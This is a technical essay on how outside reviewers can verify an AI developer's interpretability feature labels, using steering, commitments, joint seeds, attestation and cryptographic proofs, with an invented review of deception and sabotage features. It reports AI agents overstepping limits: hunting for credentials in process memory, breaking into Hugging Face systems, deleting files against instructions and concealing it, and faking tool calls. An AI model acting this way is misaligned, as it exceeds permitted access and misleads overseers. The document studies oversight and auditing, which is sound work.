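In the Mythos Preview card, one feature had an effect contrary to the plain reading of its label. A user had asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. It searched the filesystem for them and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. The feature, labeled "unsafe and risky code", was most active when the model suggested tools for reading that memory.

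If the feature promotes risky code, amplifying it should have increased the searching. When Anthropic amplified it on this transcript, the model searched much less, often because it called the task unsafe and refused to continue. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but without refusals. The model worked on the task by ordinary means and didn't consider reading the memory.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgment of it. Slight amplification would then make the action more salient, while stronger amplification would trigger a refusal. In some other settings, moderate amplification did increase misaligned actions before refusals became dominant at higher strengths. As further support, the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative, including "hateful" and "disgusted", although the similarity was weak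 (a cosine of about 0.13).

This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic describes no random-feature control for the experiment, and the published curve covers a single transcript. Without a control, a reader can't tell how much of the rise in refusals was specific to this feature.

A blinded judge would probably have picked "refusal" or "caution" for the amplified outputs, so the developer's label would have failed. Yet the label may still accurately describe what activates the feature. "Unsafe and risky code" could mean that the model is about to write such code or that it has recognised the danger. Amplifying the feature would be expected to have opposite effects under these two readings, so the developer should state its prediction before the test. The distinction also matters for safety, because a feature that helps the model stop is not a warning sign in the same way as one that leads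 it to write unsafe code.

Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, and it ran its Mythos Preview experiments on earlier versions of the model. A reviewer should therefore ask for steering results from the released model.

### When the effect fits but the label does not

A label can also pass a steering test and be wrong about what activates the feature. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selected features for their ability to make a model's responses safer. Only four of the ten most influential features activated strongly on safety-related text. The other six seemed to affect the surrounding conversation. The label "safe responses" might describe what these six do to the output, but it would poorly predict when they activate.

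Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, give a simpler example from Llama 3.1, an open model. A feature labeled "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". When they suppressed the feature on a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". Testing only prompts about drinks would probably have supported the label. The reviewer should therefore include prompts on unrelated subjects, especially ones likely to produce words spelled like those in the label.

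### How layer, strength and context change the result

Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic steering results of Templeton and colleagues, then looked for cases where steering failed. Some outputs changed unexpectedly with strength:

| Label | Prompt | Output at each strength |
|---|---|---|
| "Mentions of tennis and related terms" | "My favorite sport is" | Baseball at 0, soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
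| "References to the effects of coffee on health" | "My favorite drink is" | A margarita at 0, coffee at 5, hot tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| "References to pigeons and airborne topics" | "An example for a bird is" | A hummingbird at 0, an American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

A reviewer who tried only strength 1 would have rejected the tennis label. At strength 8, the coffee feature also began to damage the model's grammar, while other features had no visible effect below 10, so no single strength suits every feature.

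Steering worked best in the middle layers. It tended to make the output chaotic in early layers and to have little influence in late ones. This seems to conflict with the results of Paulo and colleagues, whose scores were higher in later layers, probably because they increased the steering strength until each feature changed the output by a set amount, which compensates for a weak influence. Three features in different layers were all labeled "references to coffee" but had different steering effects, so a result for one feature does not carry over to another with the same label.

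Ronge and colleagues say that these selected examples are not representative. The examples show that failures are easy to find, but not how common failures are. Each is also a single output from a fixed random seed, so the switch from baseball to soccer could be chance. A reviewer should request several outputs for each prompt and strength.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that deception, power seeking and hallucination were among the easiest behaviours to steer, while steering often failed for complex formatting rules, such as starting every sentence with a vowel. If this also holds for SAE features, a feature's failure to change the labelled behaviour is stronger evidence against a "deception" label than against a label for a complex formatting rule.

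Ronge and colleagues conclude that safety work should focus less on what features represent and more on the effects of manipulating them. That focus would suit a developer that uses steering to control its model. But when a safety report cites a feature's activity as evidence of what the model was doing, the reviewer still needs to know what activates the feature.

### What steered outputs disclose

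The outputs sent to the reviewer don't contain the developer's activating examples, unless steering makes the model repeat memorised training text. The larger risk is that steering weakens the model's safeguards, so that it answers requests it would normally refuse. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's recognition of tests, cooperation with human misuse increased more than any other type of misaligned behaviour. If a model has strong hacking skills, the outputs could include working attacks.

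A reviewer may not be able to predict this from the feature's label. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that steering for traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as openness, can interfere with safety training. The random controls carry the same risk, as the collapse in refusals showed. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes earlier research which found that the overlap between a steering direction and the refusal direction predicts how much safety a model loses. The developer can calculate this overlap before running any prompts, though removing the overlapping part does not fully restore safety.

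The reviewer can avoid most of the danger by using harmless prompts. If the claim concerns dangerous requests, the judge can read the outputs on the developer's premises and release only the chosen labels and the number of refusals. If the developer returns the output text, it should screen every output, including those from random features, and report how many it withheld for each feature and strength. The withheld outputs may be the ones that changed most, so omitting them without saying so could make the feature's effect look too small.

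## How can a reviewer trust results computed on the developer's machines?

In most of these tests, the developer runs the model and sends back counts, activations or scores. The reviewer can't see the data behind them, so they can't tell a wrong result from a right one, whether the error is accidental or deliberate.

| What could be wrong | By accident | By design |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An engineer loads an earlier snapshot | The developer tests whichever version does best |
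| SAE | Two SAEs for the same layer have similar file names | The developer picks the SAE whose features best fit the labels |
| Examples | A search filter skips part of the corpus | The developer removes embarrassing passages |
| Labels | Someone tidies the wording after the test | The developer rewrites the labels that failed |
| Responses | A script matches texts with the wrong results | The developer returns activations from a different text |

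Each safeguard covers only some of these problems.

### Committing to the records in advance

Before the reviewer chooses any features or texts, the developer should commit to the model, the SAE, the feature list with its labels, the corpus and the example store (the activating examples with their activations). A commitment relies on a hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

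Suppose the developer has four labels. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Feature | Label | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | "deception" | h₁ = 7c1e |
| 102 | "secrecy" | h₂ = e09b |
| 103 | "Arabic script" | h₃ = 41d6 |
| 104 | "flattery" | h₄ = b582 |

The developer computes each fingerprint from the feature number, the label and a secret random number. Without the random number, a reviewer could hash every plausible label and find the one that matches. The developer then combines the fingerprints in pairs:

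a = H(h₁, h₂) = 93fa

b = H(h₃, h₄) = 0c27

root = H(a, b) = 5ed8

The developer publishes only the root. Suppose feature 101 later fails a test, and the developer claims that its label was always "the word 'secretly'". To prove this, the developer has to send the reviewer the label, its random number, h₂ and b. The reviewer hashes the new label and gets 2fa4 instead of 7c1e. Combining this with h₂ and then with b gives 68b0, which doesn't match the published root, so the reviewer detects the edit without seeing the other three labels. For a million records, the developer would send only 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, along with the record.

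A commitment shows that a record has not changed since publication, but not that the record was correct or complete, or that the developer used it in the test. The developer could publish several roots and later choose among them, so the safety report should state a single one. If someone finds a typo in a label, the developer can publish the correction next to the original.

### A seed that neither side controls

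If the reviewer supplies the random seed, the developer can't keep drawing samples until one looks good. But a reviewer who knew where a particular private record was stored could look for a seed that selects it. They can avoid both problems by choosing the seed together:

1. The developer picks a long random number u and sends its fingerprint H(u).
2. The reviewer picks a random number v and sends it.
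3. The developer reveals u, and the reviewer checks it against the fingerprint.
4. Both compute the seed H(u, v).

The developer can't change u after seeing v, and the reviewer picks v without knowing u. The developer could still refuse to reveal u if it dislikes the resulting sample, so the reviewer should count a refusal as a failed test. A joint seed makes the selection random only among the records the developer committed to.

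### Repeated and planted items

The reviewer can also check the returned numbers against each other. If the same text appears in two batches under different codes, its activations should match. Two texts with the same opening should have the same activations on that opening, because a feature's activation does not depend on later tokens. The reviewer should set a tolerance in advance, since small differences are normal. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving a language model's computations, notes that ordinary floating-point results vary with the software and how it groups the inputs.

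Repeated items can reveal mixed-up results and carelessly invented numbers, but not a mistake that affects every run in the same way, such as loading the wrong SAE. To catch that kind of mistake, the reviewer can request a few control features with mechanical meanings, such as Arabic script, and plant texts that should activate them. If the developer loaded a different SAE, the same feature numbers would refer to unrelated directions, so these controls would probably fail.

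The reviewer can also plant passages in the corpus before the developer searches it for activating examples. If an accidental filter drops 10% of passages at random, the chance that 30 planted passages all survive is about 4%. This check doesn't work against deliberate filtering if the developer can recognise the reviewer's passages.

### How much a reviewer must see to notice a swapped response

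Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor can tell when a developer has returned a model's response to a different input. In their framework, a researcher varies three resources: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries) and compute (the size of the detector the auditor trains). The researcher trains detectors for every combination and compares their performance. If two combinations do equally well, an auditor could accept less of one resource in exchange for more of another.

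For this task, the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers that each sort inputs of five numbers into two classes. An honest response came from the auditor's query. A manipulated one came from the most similar input that the classifier put in the other class with about the same confidence. They then tested the detectors on classifiers the detectors had not seen. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

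When the detector saw only the predicted class, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the detector. Adding the raw score behind the prediction raised it by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output then added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, while larger detectors rarely helped. Access to internals therefore mattered most, although these gains add up to an average AUROC of only about 0.69. When the task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups, data and compute mattered more than access.

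The main limit is the size of the audited models. Only the third task, lie detection, used language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access mattered there too, but nearly all the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on new kinds. The manipulated responses also contained genuine internals from another input, so the results don't show whether an auditor could detect invented internals.

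The study supports asking for more than one feature's activations when reviewing labels. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activity is harder than changing a prediction. Similarly, a developer that replaced the reviewer's text with another would also have to make the control features' activations fit the reviewer's text.

### Opening a random sample to one cleared person

The developer can let one cleared person read a small random sample of its records on site. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest a similar arrangement, in which part of an audit team sees sensitive information on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. For each record, this person checks that:

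- the record matches the published root
- the model and SAE give the reported activation when the developer reruns the passage
- the judge was right about whether the passage fits the label

If a fraction *q* of the records are wrong, a random sample of *n* includes at least one wrong record with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the samples from each activation band. If 5% are wrong, a reviewer who opens 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

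| Share of records altered | Chance that 60 records reveal it | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

The check discloses little text, since 60 passages of 32 tokens come to 1,920 tokens, but it can easily miss targeted changes. Suppose a review covers 50 features with 300 examples each, and the developer has altered 12 examples of the one feature that matters most. Sixty examples drawn from all 15,000 would include an altered one only about 5% of the time. If all 60 came from that feature, the chance would be about 94%. The reviewer should draw a separate sample for each feature behind a report's main claims.

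To test whether records are missing from the example store, the reviewer has to start from the corpus, rerun random passages and check that every activating one is in the store. The reviewer can't find this out by opening the records that are there. If a feature is active on 1 passage in 1,000, finding 60 activating passages takes about 60,000 random ones. That is too many for a person to read, but a program can check them without showing them to anyone.

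### Hardware attestation

The reviewer then has to trust that the developer ran the right program. Some processors can attest to this. The chip measures the code as it loads and signs the measurement with a secret key, and the reviewer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The reviewer can choose or inspect a program that compares the model, SAE and corpus with their commitments, runs the test and releases only the totals. If the chip's signature also covers the result, the developer can't replace the result afterwards.

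Attestation shows which code ran, but not that the code does what its name suggests. An attested run of the delphi library, for example, would have reproduced the error in its "center examples" setting. As Solberg points out, attestation also depends on trusting the hardware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, an overview of published figures, attestation on Nvidia's H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This matters more than usual because the developer may have the machine in its own building. Running the test at a third party's data centre would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to send its model there.

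### What cryptographic proofs cost

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without relying on trusted hardware or letting the reviewer see the model's weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else. The cost has fallen far enough to make such proofs possible for large models, as these figures from different hardware show:

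| System | Model | Proving speed | Proof size | Zero-knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds per run | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (401 billion parameters) | About 111 tokens per second | About 19 MB per request | Yes |

The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Solberg, who built Sable, also describes FlashProve, a competing system from Anthropic. Proving a run with Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing it and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. One processor core can check the proof in 19 seconds. At these speeds, proving a run over 10 million tokens on one graphics card would take about 63 hours with Sable and 25 hours with FlashProve.

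Committing to a model's weights in a form that such proofs can use also takes time. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters on models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a model with 400 billion parameters would take 14 to 16 hours, but the developer would need to do this only once per model.

The larger obstacle is that Sable proves which tokens a model produced, not a feature's activations. Adding one feature to the proof should take little extra computation, because its activation is a single weighted sum of the model's internal activity, but Solberg does not demonstrate this. Sable also replaces the model with a version that uses only whole-number arithmetic. This version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its feature activations could differ too. The developer would have to show that they don't, or deploy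 the whole-number version. Solberg also warns that, because Sable is not zero-knowledge, about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the developer commits to all the intermediate values of a run and then opens a few at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B. This spot check can miss small changes, and each opening reveals some weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity to detect unauthorised changes to the model. Checking a fingerprint requires access to the model, so this method suits a cleared person on site better than an outside reviewer.

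Even a perfect proof shows only that the developer ran the agreed calculation on the data it committed to, not that the corpus was suitable or that the label is good.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Goyal and colleagues use the outside investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, as an example of an auditor with too little authority. Most of their account agrees with METR's own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

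| Account by Goyal and colleagues | METR's report |
|---|---|
| Three researchers | Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research |
| Six days at OpenAI | Two days at first, then two more visits at OpenAI's invitation |
| Seven agreed questions | The same, including one that OpenAI requested |
| No access to the main model involved | The same, and OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either |
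| OpenAI could redact any non-public information | The same, except for the high-level scope and terms |

METR adds that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. METR and Redwood Research assessed the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, so Goyal and colleagues go too far in calling the METR and Redwood assessment the sole external investigation.

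The investigation also shows how a developer's selection can limit what outsiders see. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted that the data were incomplete, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

METR tested whether the larger collection was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from a separate copy of the board and searching the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. A label reviewer can use the same method whenever the developer has two independent records of the same events.

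Commitments would not have solved every problem with these records. METR estimates that agents faked some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments. If OpenAI had committed to the transcripts afterwards, it would have committed to the faked calls too.

When the report was posted on the forum LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, commenters objected that an investigation can't be independent if the company controls its scope, redactions and future access. METR acknowledges part of this concern. It knew that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Cryptography could help with redactions, though it can't remove that pressure. Investigators could publish a fingerprint of their unredacted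 report, and a regulator who later obtained the full text could use it to confirm that the report was unchanged.

### Mutual privacy and plain access

Most of these safeguards protect the developer's information, but the reviewer's test sets and planted items also need to stay secret. In a 2025 position paper, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argue that effective outside evaluation of proprietary systems requires privacy for both sides. A reviewer could then reuse the same texts on several versions of a model, or on models from competing developers, and compare the results directly.

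Two cryptographic methods can keep the reviewer's texts hidden from the developer. In secure multi-party computation, the two sides compute a result together without revealing their inputs to each other. With homomorphic encryption, the developer could run its model on encrypted texts. According to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026), both add significant overhead. An attested machine would add less overhead, and the reviewer could encrypt the texts so that only the agreed program can read them. The developer then couldn't screen the texts for attempts to extract private information, so the program would have to limit what it returns.

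One objection to these methods is that a developer might offer them in place of direct access. A proof establishes only the claim that the two sides agreed to check. A developer could validly prove that 48 of the 50 strongest examples of the toy feature are about deception, but the label would still be misleading, as a person reading the examples would soon notice. METR's investigation improved because OpenAI shared more transcripts, and METR also found it helpful to question the company's researchers.

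Waiting for stronger technical guarantees could also delay reviews that are possible now. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and say that only the highest can rule out material deception by the audited company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible but recommend starting audits at the lower ones.

A visitor with plain access may see only what the developer has selected. Commitments and joint seeds address this with little extra work and no special hardware, so a reviewer should ask for them along with access. If a developer offers only a proof, the reviewer can still ask the developer to let one cleared person read 60 randomly chosen examples.

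## What would one complete review look like, and what could it conclude?

This case and its numbers are invented. A developer states in a safety report that 12 features related to deception and sabotage "stayed at baseline" in 500 test transcripts, and concludes that the model neither deceived nor sabotaged anyone. The reviewer cannot see any of the features' activating examples. When the reviewer asks what "baseline" means, the developer replies that each feature has an activation threshold and that none of the 12 passed its threshold in any transcript.

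The developer can't prove this claim by citing the model's good behaviour. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that a model that hides deception during testing leaves the same record as one that never deceives. They call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion. This claim is fragile in both ways until someone tests the labels.

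### The order of requests

1. The developer commits to the model, the SAE, the labels, the thresholds, the corpus and the 500 transcripts with their activations. The reviewer commits to the test texts and the pass marks.
2. The two sides choose a joint seed and use it to pick features that the report did not name.
3. A scorer that the reviewer chose and calibrated judges 100 hidden examples above each feature's threshold and 100 below it.
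4. The same scorer does 20 trials of blinded matching for each feature.
5. The developer runs the reviewer's secret test set, which has 100 transcripts that fit each label and 100 near negatives.
6. One cleared person checks a random sample of the records on site.
7. The developer corrects factual errors in the draft, and the reviewer publishes the result with the developer's reply.

The developer and the reviewer both make their commitments first because every later request shows the developer what the reviewer is looking for, and a developer who hasn't committed could reword a label or move a threshold in response. The reviewer's commitment protects the developer by preventing the reviewer from choosing texts or pass marks after seeing early results. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, metrics and criteria in advance for this reason. Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot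 for other kinds of internal evidence, in which an independent body can also set minimum pass marks so that the developer can't negotiate them down.

The secret test set comes late because the reviewer can use it only once. If the reviewer discovers during the earlier steps that the developer loaded the wrong SAE, the developer can repeat those steps without using up any secret texts. The reviewer leaves out steering because the claim is only about when the features are active.

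### Pass marks for 12 labels

A label tested alone passes the matching test with 9 correct picks out of 20. If all 12 labels were useless, the chance that at least one would pass is about 39%. Dividing the 5% significance level by 12 gives 0.42%, which raises the pass mark to 11 and brings that chance below 5%.

For the other tests, the reviewer wants evidence that the true rate is above one half. A result of 59 out of 100 would be enough if the reviewer were testing one label, but with 12 labels, each needs at least 64. The reviewer doesn't have to divide the significance level again by the number of tests, because a label counts as supported only if it passes all of them.

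The stricter marks will fail some good labels by chance. A feature with a true sensitivity of 70% would score below 64, and so fail, about 8% of the time. The reviewer should therefore publish the numbers along with the verdicts.

### The numbers returned

"Strong" examples are above the developer's threshold and "weak" ones are below it. The last column of numbers is the feature's sensitivity at that threshold.

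| Feature and label | Correct picks (of 20) | Strong examples that fit (of 100) | Weak examples that fit (of 100) | True cases above threshold (of 100) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lying to the user | 17 | 94 | 76 | 80 | Supported |
| 2. Concealing errors | 12 | 90 | 20 | 34 | Too narrow |
| 3. Sabotaging code | 18 | 95 | 86 | 11 | Too broad |
| 4. Strategic manipulation | 16 | 88 | 70 | 71 | Supported |
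| 5. Falsifying test results | 17 | 92 | 78 | 83 | Supported |
| 6. Deception | 10 | 92 | 19 | 6 | Too broad and too narrow |
| 7. Evading oversight | 15 | 85 | 68 | 66 | Supported |
| 8. Hiding abilities | 16 | 90 | 74 | 22 | Too broad |
| 9. Secret plans | 13 | 81 | 31 | 69 | Too narrow |
| 10. Destroying data | 16 | 87 | 72 | 24 | Too broad |
| 11. Inserting backdoors | 16 | 91 | 77 | Refused | Untestable |
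| 12. Misaligned intent | – | – | – | – | Untestable |

A label that is too broad covers texts that don't activate the feature, and one that is too narrow misses texts that do. Feature 6 would have passed matching with a single label, but that label doesn't fit 12.

The reviewer could not test two of the labels, for different reasons. The developer refused to run the test set for feature 11 because the results could help someone write backdoors (hidden ways into a program) that avoid its monitoring. For feature 12, three readers agreed on only 9 of the 100 texts written to fit "misaligned intent", so the reviewer had too few agreed answers to test the label against.

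### What each failure does to the claim of silence

Suppose that *k* of the 500 transcripts contain the labelled behaviour, and the feature has sensitivity *s*. If its misses are independent, the chance that it stays below its threshold in all of them is

P(silent) = (1 − s)ᵏ

If the model lied to a user in one transcript, feature 1 would have a 20% chance of missing it. If the model lied in two, the chance of missing both would be 4%. Feature 1 did not activate, which is good evidence that the model did not lie to users repeatedly, though the feature could have missed a single lie.

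Feature 2 passed the matching test although most of its weak activations don't fit the label. Strong activations make up 30% of its examples, so about 41% of all its examples fit, and a label with that precision should get about 11 correct picks. The developer treated weak activations as baseline, but 52 of the 100 true cases in the test set activated the feature only weakly. The developer can therefore say only that the feature was never strongly active in the 500 transcripts, which is compatible with up to seven transcripts in which the model concealed an error. With a lower threshold the feature would catch 86% of true cases, but someone would have to read the 140 transcripts in which it was weakly active.

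Feature 3 has the opposite problem. It is precise at every level, so an activation would have been good evidence of sabotage. But it misses 89% of true cases, so up to 25 transcripts could contain sabotaged code even though the feature did not activate. Allowing for sampling error, its sensitivity could be as low as 6%, which would raise that limit to about 50.

Feature 9 also fails on weak activations, but this hardly weakens a claim of silence, because 69% of true cases activate it above the threshold. Poor precision weakens such a claim only if the developer has to set the threshold so high that true cases fall below it.

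The formula may unduly favor the developer. A model might deceive in much the same way each time, so a feature that misses one case could miss them all.

None of the four supported labels is about sabotage. The three sabotage labels, on features 3, 10 and 11, are either too broad or untestable. The review therefore partly supports the developer's claims about deception and gives almost no support to its claims about sabotage.

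### Features that the report did not name

The developer may have chosen to report these 12 features because they were silent. To check, the reviewer supplies search terms, and the developer searches its committed list and finds 85 features with labels about deception or sabotage. They use the joint seed to pick 30 at random from the 73 that the report left out. Four of the 30 passed their thresholds in the same 500 transcripts, which suggests that about ten of the 73 did.

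This means that the report gave an incomplete picture, but it does not prove that the developer picked features because they were inactive. Of the 42 features checked, four were active, and chance alone would put all four among the 30 unnamed ones about 24% of the time. The four features were active in 14 transcripts, which the cleared person reads on site. In 12, the model was only reading about deception. In the other two, it deleted files the user had told it to keep and did not mention this. Feature 10, "destroying data", missed both deletions, which a feature with 24% sensitivity would do 58% of the time.

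Of 30 features drawn with the same seed from the whole SAE, regardless of label, 29 also stayed below their thresholds. Most features are inactive most of the time, so finding 12 inactive features is unremarkable unless the reviewer knows that those features respond to the behaviour in question.

### The tests compared

| Test | What it establishes | Developer discloses | Reviewer discloses | Main failure |
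|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from a stratified sample | Precision at each activation level | Totals and the share of examples in each band | Which features matter | The judge is lenient |
| Blinded matching | The label fits better than similar ones | How often the judge picked each label | The wrong labels | The wrong labels are easy to rule out |
| New label from the reviewer's text | Whether another description predicts better | Activations on that text | The corpus | The text rarely activates the feature |
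| Secret test set | Sensitivity on the cases that matter | One activation per text | Every text | The texts differ from real cases |
| Independent scorer with planted labels | The scorer's error rates | Nothing, if the scorer runs on site | The prompt and the planted labels | Real labels are harder than planted ones |
| Steering | The feature's effect on output | Steered outputs | The prompts | The effect differs from what activates the feature |
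| Sample of unnamed features | Whether the named features are typical | Which features passed their thresholds | The search terms | Relevant features have misleading labels |
| Commitments and on-site checks | The records are unchanged and the results match them | A few passages, to one person | The features selected | The records were wrong from the start |

### What remains possible at each access level

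A reviewer's access depends partly on who they are. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access, a limited view of a model's internals, as typical for trusted third-party auditors. Outside researchers usually have black-box access, seeing only inputs and outputs.

Two frameworks from January 2026 divide access into levels. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, according to what the evaluator can use and learn. The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how confident an auditor can be, and they cover the whole company as well as its models. The levels correspond only roughly:

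| Access | Levels | What the reviewer can do | What the reviewer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | AL1, AAL-1 | Write test texts, collect deceptive transcripts from model versions with fewer safeguards, and request numbers | Every activation and count |
| Grey-box | AL2, AAL-2 | Learn how the developer scored its labels and, at AAL-2, repeat a sample of its evaluations | That the sampled records are representative |
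| White-box | AL3, AAL-3 | Run the test set and steering directly, and read internal transcripts | That the monitoring of the company's systems works |
| Continuous verification | AAL-4 | Use attested hardware and tamper-evident logs to detect selective disclosure | Very little |

The developer could compute everything in the invented review for a reviewer with black-box access. A higher access level mainly lets the reviewer check more of the results. It is unclear which level covers feature activations, because Charnock and colleagues class observing inner activations as grey-box access but list activations only at AL3.

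Neither framework sets out a test for feature labels. Charnock and colleagues ask for assertions about internal evaluations at AL1, so a developer at that level could simply assert that its labels had passed its own tests. They ask for detailed methods at AL2, and full reports and transcripts at AL3. Brundage and colleagues include access to model internals at AAL-2 to help auditors find hidden abilities. At AAL-3, they include comprehensive interpretability research.

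### Whether anyone has published such a review

As of late November 2026, no one appears to have published an outside review that tests a developer's feature labels this way. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models.

Access has since widened. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of its risk reports. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch article, Anthropic can't block METR's publications but can ask it to remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may explain publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal.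 A METR team with this access could probably read activating examples and publish counts without the text itself.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse model internals, so it is the most likely of the four to test labels. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Another assessor, Apollo Research, plans to publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess.

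Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes a format that would suit feature labels. The evaluator tries to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and reports the result publicly.

### Wording a limited finding

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report state its scope, its level of assurance and any exclusions, with the reasons for them, including denied access. For the invented case, the finding could read:

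> The developer claims that 12 features related to deception and sabotage stayed at baseline in 500 test transcripts. The reviewer tested the labels using numbers that the developer computed. One cleared person checked 240 activating examples and 14 transcripts on site, and the reviewer saw no other examples. This finding provides limited assurance. The evidence supports four labels: lying to the user, strategic manipulation, falsifying test results and evading oversight. If more than two transcripts had contained one of these behaviours, its feature would probably have passed its threshold. The reviewer gives no weight to the fact that features 11 and 12 stayed at baseline, because the developer declined to run the test set for feature 11, citing the security of its monitoring, and the reviewer could not define a test for feature 12. The evidence does not support the claim that the model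 did not sabotage its work, because a sample of features that the developer had not named led to two transcripts in which the model deleted files against instructions.

This wording puts the refusal next to its consequence, so a reader can't mistake "not tested" for "no problem found". The 240 examples are 60 for each supported label, because the conclusion relies on those labels.

### The developer's burden and the weight of an untestable label

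A developer could reasonably object to the work involved. Running 2,000 test transcripts is cheap, but someone has to write and check the scoring program, screen what leaves the building and supervise the visitor. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the employees with the right skills may not have time. The review would also have to be repeated for each new model. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put major releases at roughly one every 110 days. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that a full audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. A review of 12 labels would be a small part of either audit.

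The developer can also cite security, as it did for feature 11. And it could argue that the review puts open companies at a disadvantage, because a company that publishes no feature evidence has no labels to defend. If reviews are too demanding, developers may stop publishing such evidence.

Some of this burden is avoidable. Goyal and colleagues suggest that developers and auditors can negotiate access, data and computing power together. For feature 11, the developer could report only how many of the 200 texts passed the threshold, from which an attacker could learn little about any particular wording. It could also have its internal auditors, who report to the board, read the examples and certify the counts. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to provide credible assurance on its own, but it could supplement an outside review.

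The reviewer argues that an untestable label should carry no weight. The developer chose which test to refuse. If the reviewer assumed that feature 11 was about as sensitive as the ten features with results, which average 47%, a developer would gain by refusing every test it expected to go badly. The objection about openness is weaker than it looks, because giving a label no weight only leaves the developer where it would be if it had never cited the feature.

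Giving a label no weight is different from counting the refusal against the developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing this adverse inference, as in financial auditing, when a company refuses access without adequate justification. The developer has an adequate reason for withholding text-by-text results for feature 11, but if it also refused to return a single total, the reviewer would have grounds to suspect that the result was poor.

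The rule should apply only to the use that the reviewer could not test. Feature 11 passed the precision tests, so an activation would still be a reason to investigate, even though a lack of activation would not be evidence of anything. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that if nobody can reproduce internal evidence to the required standard, regulators should narrow the claims they ask developers to support rather than accept weaker evidence for them.
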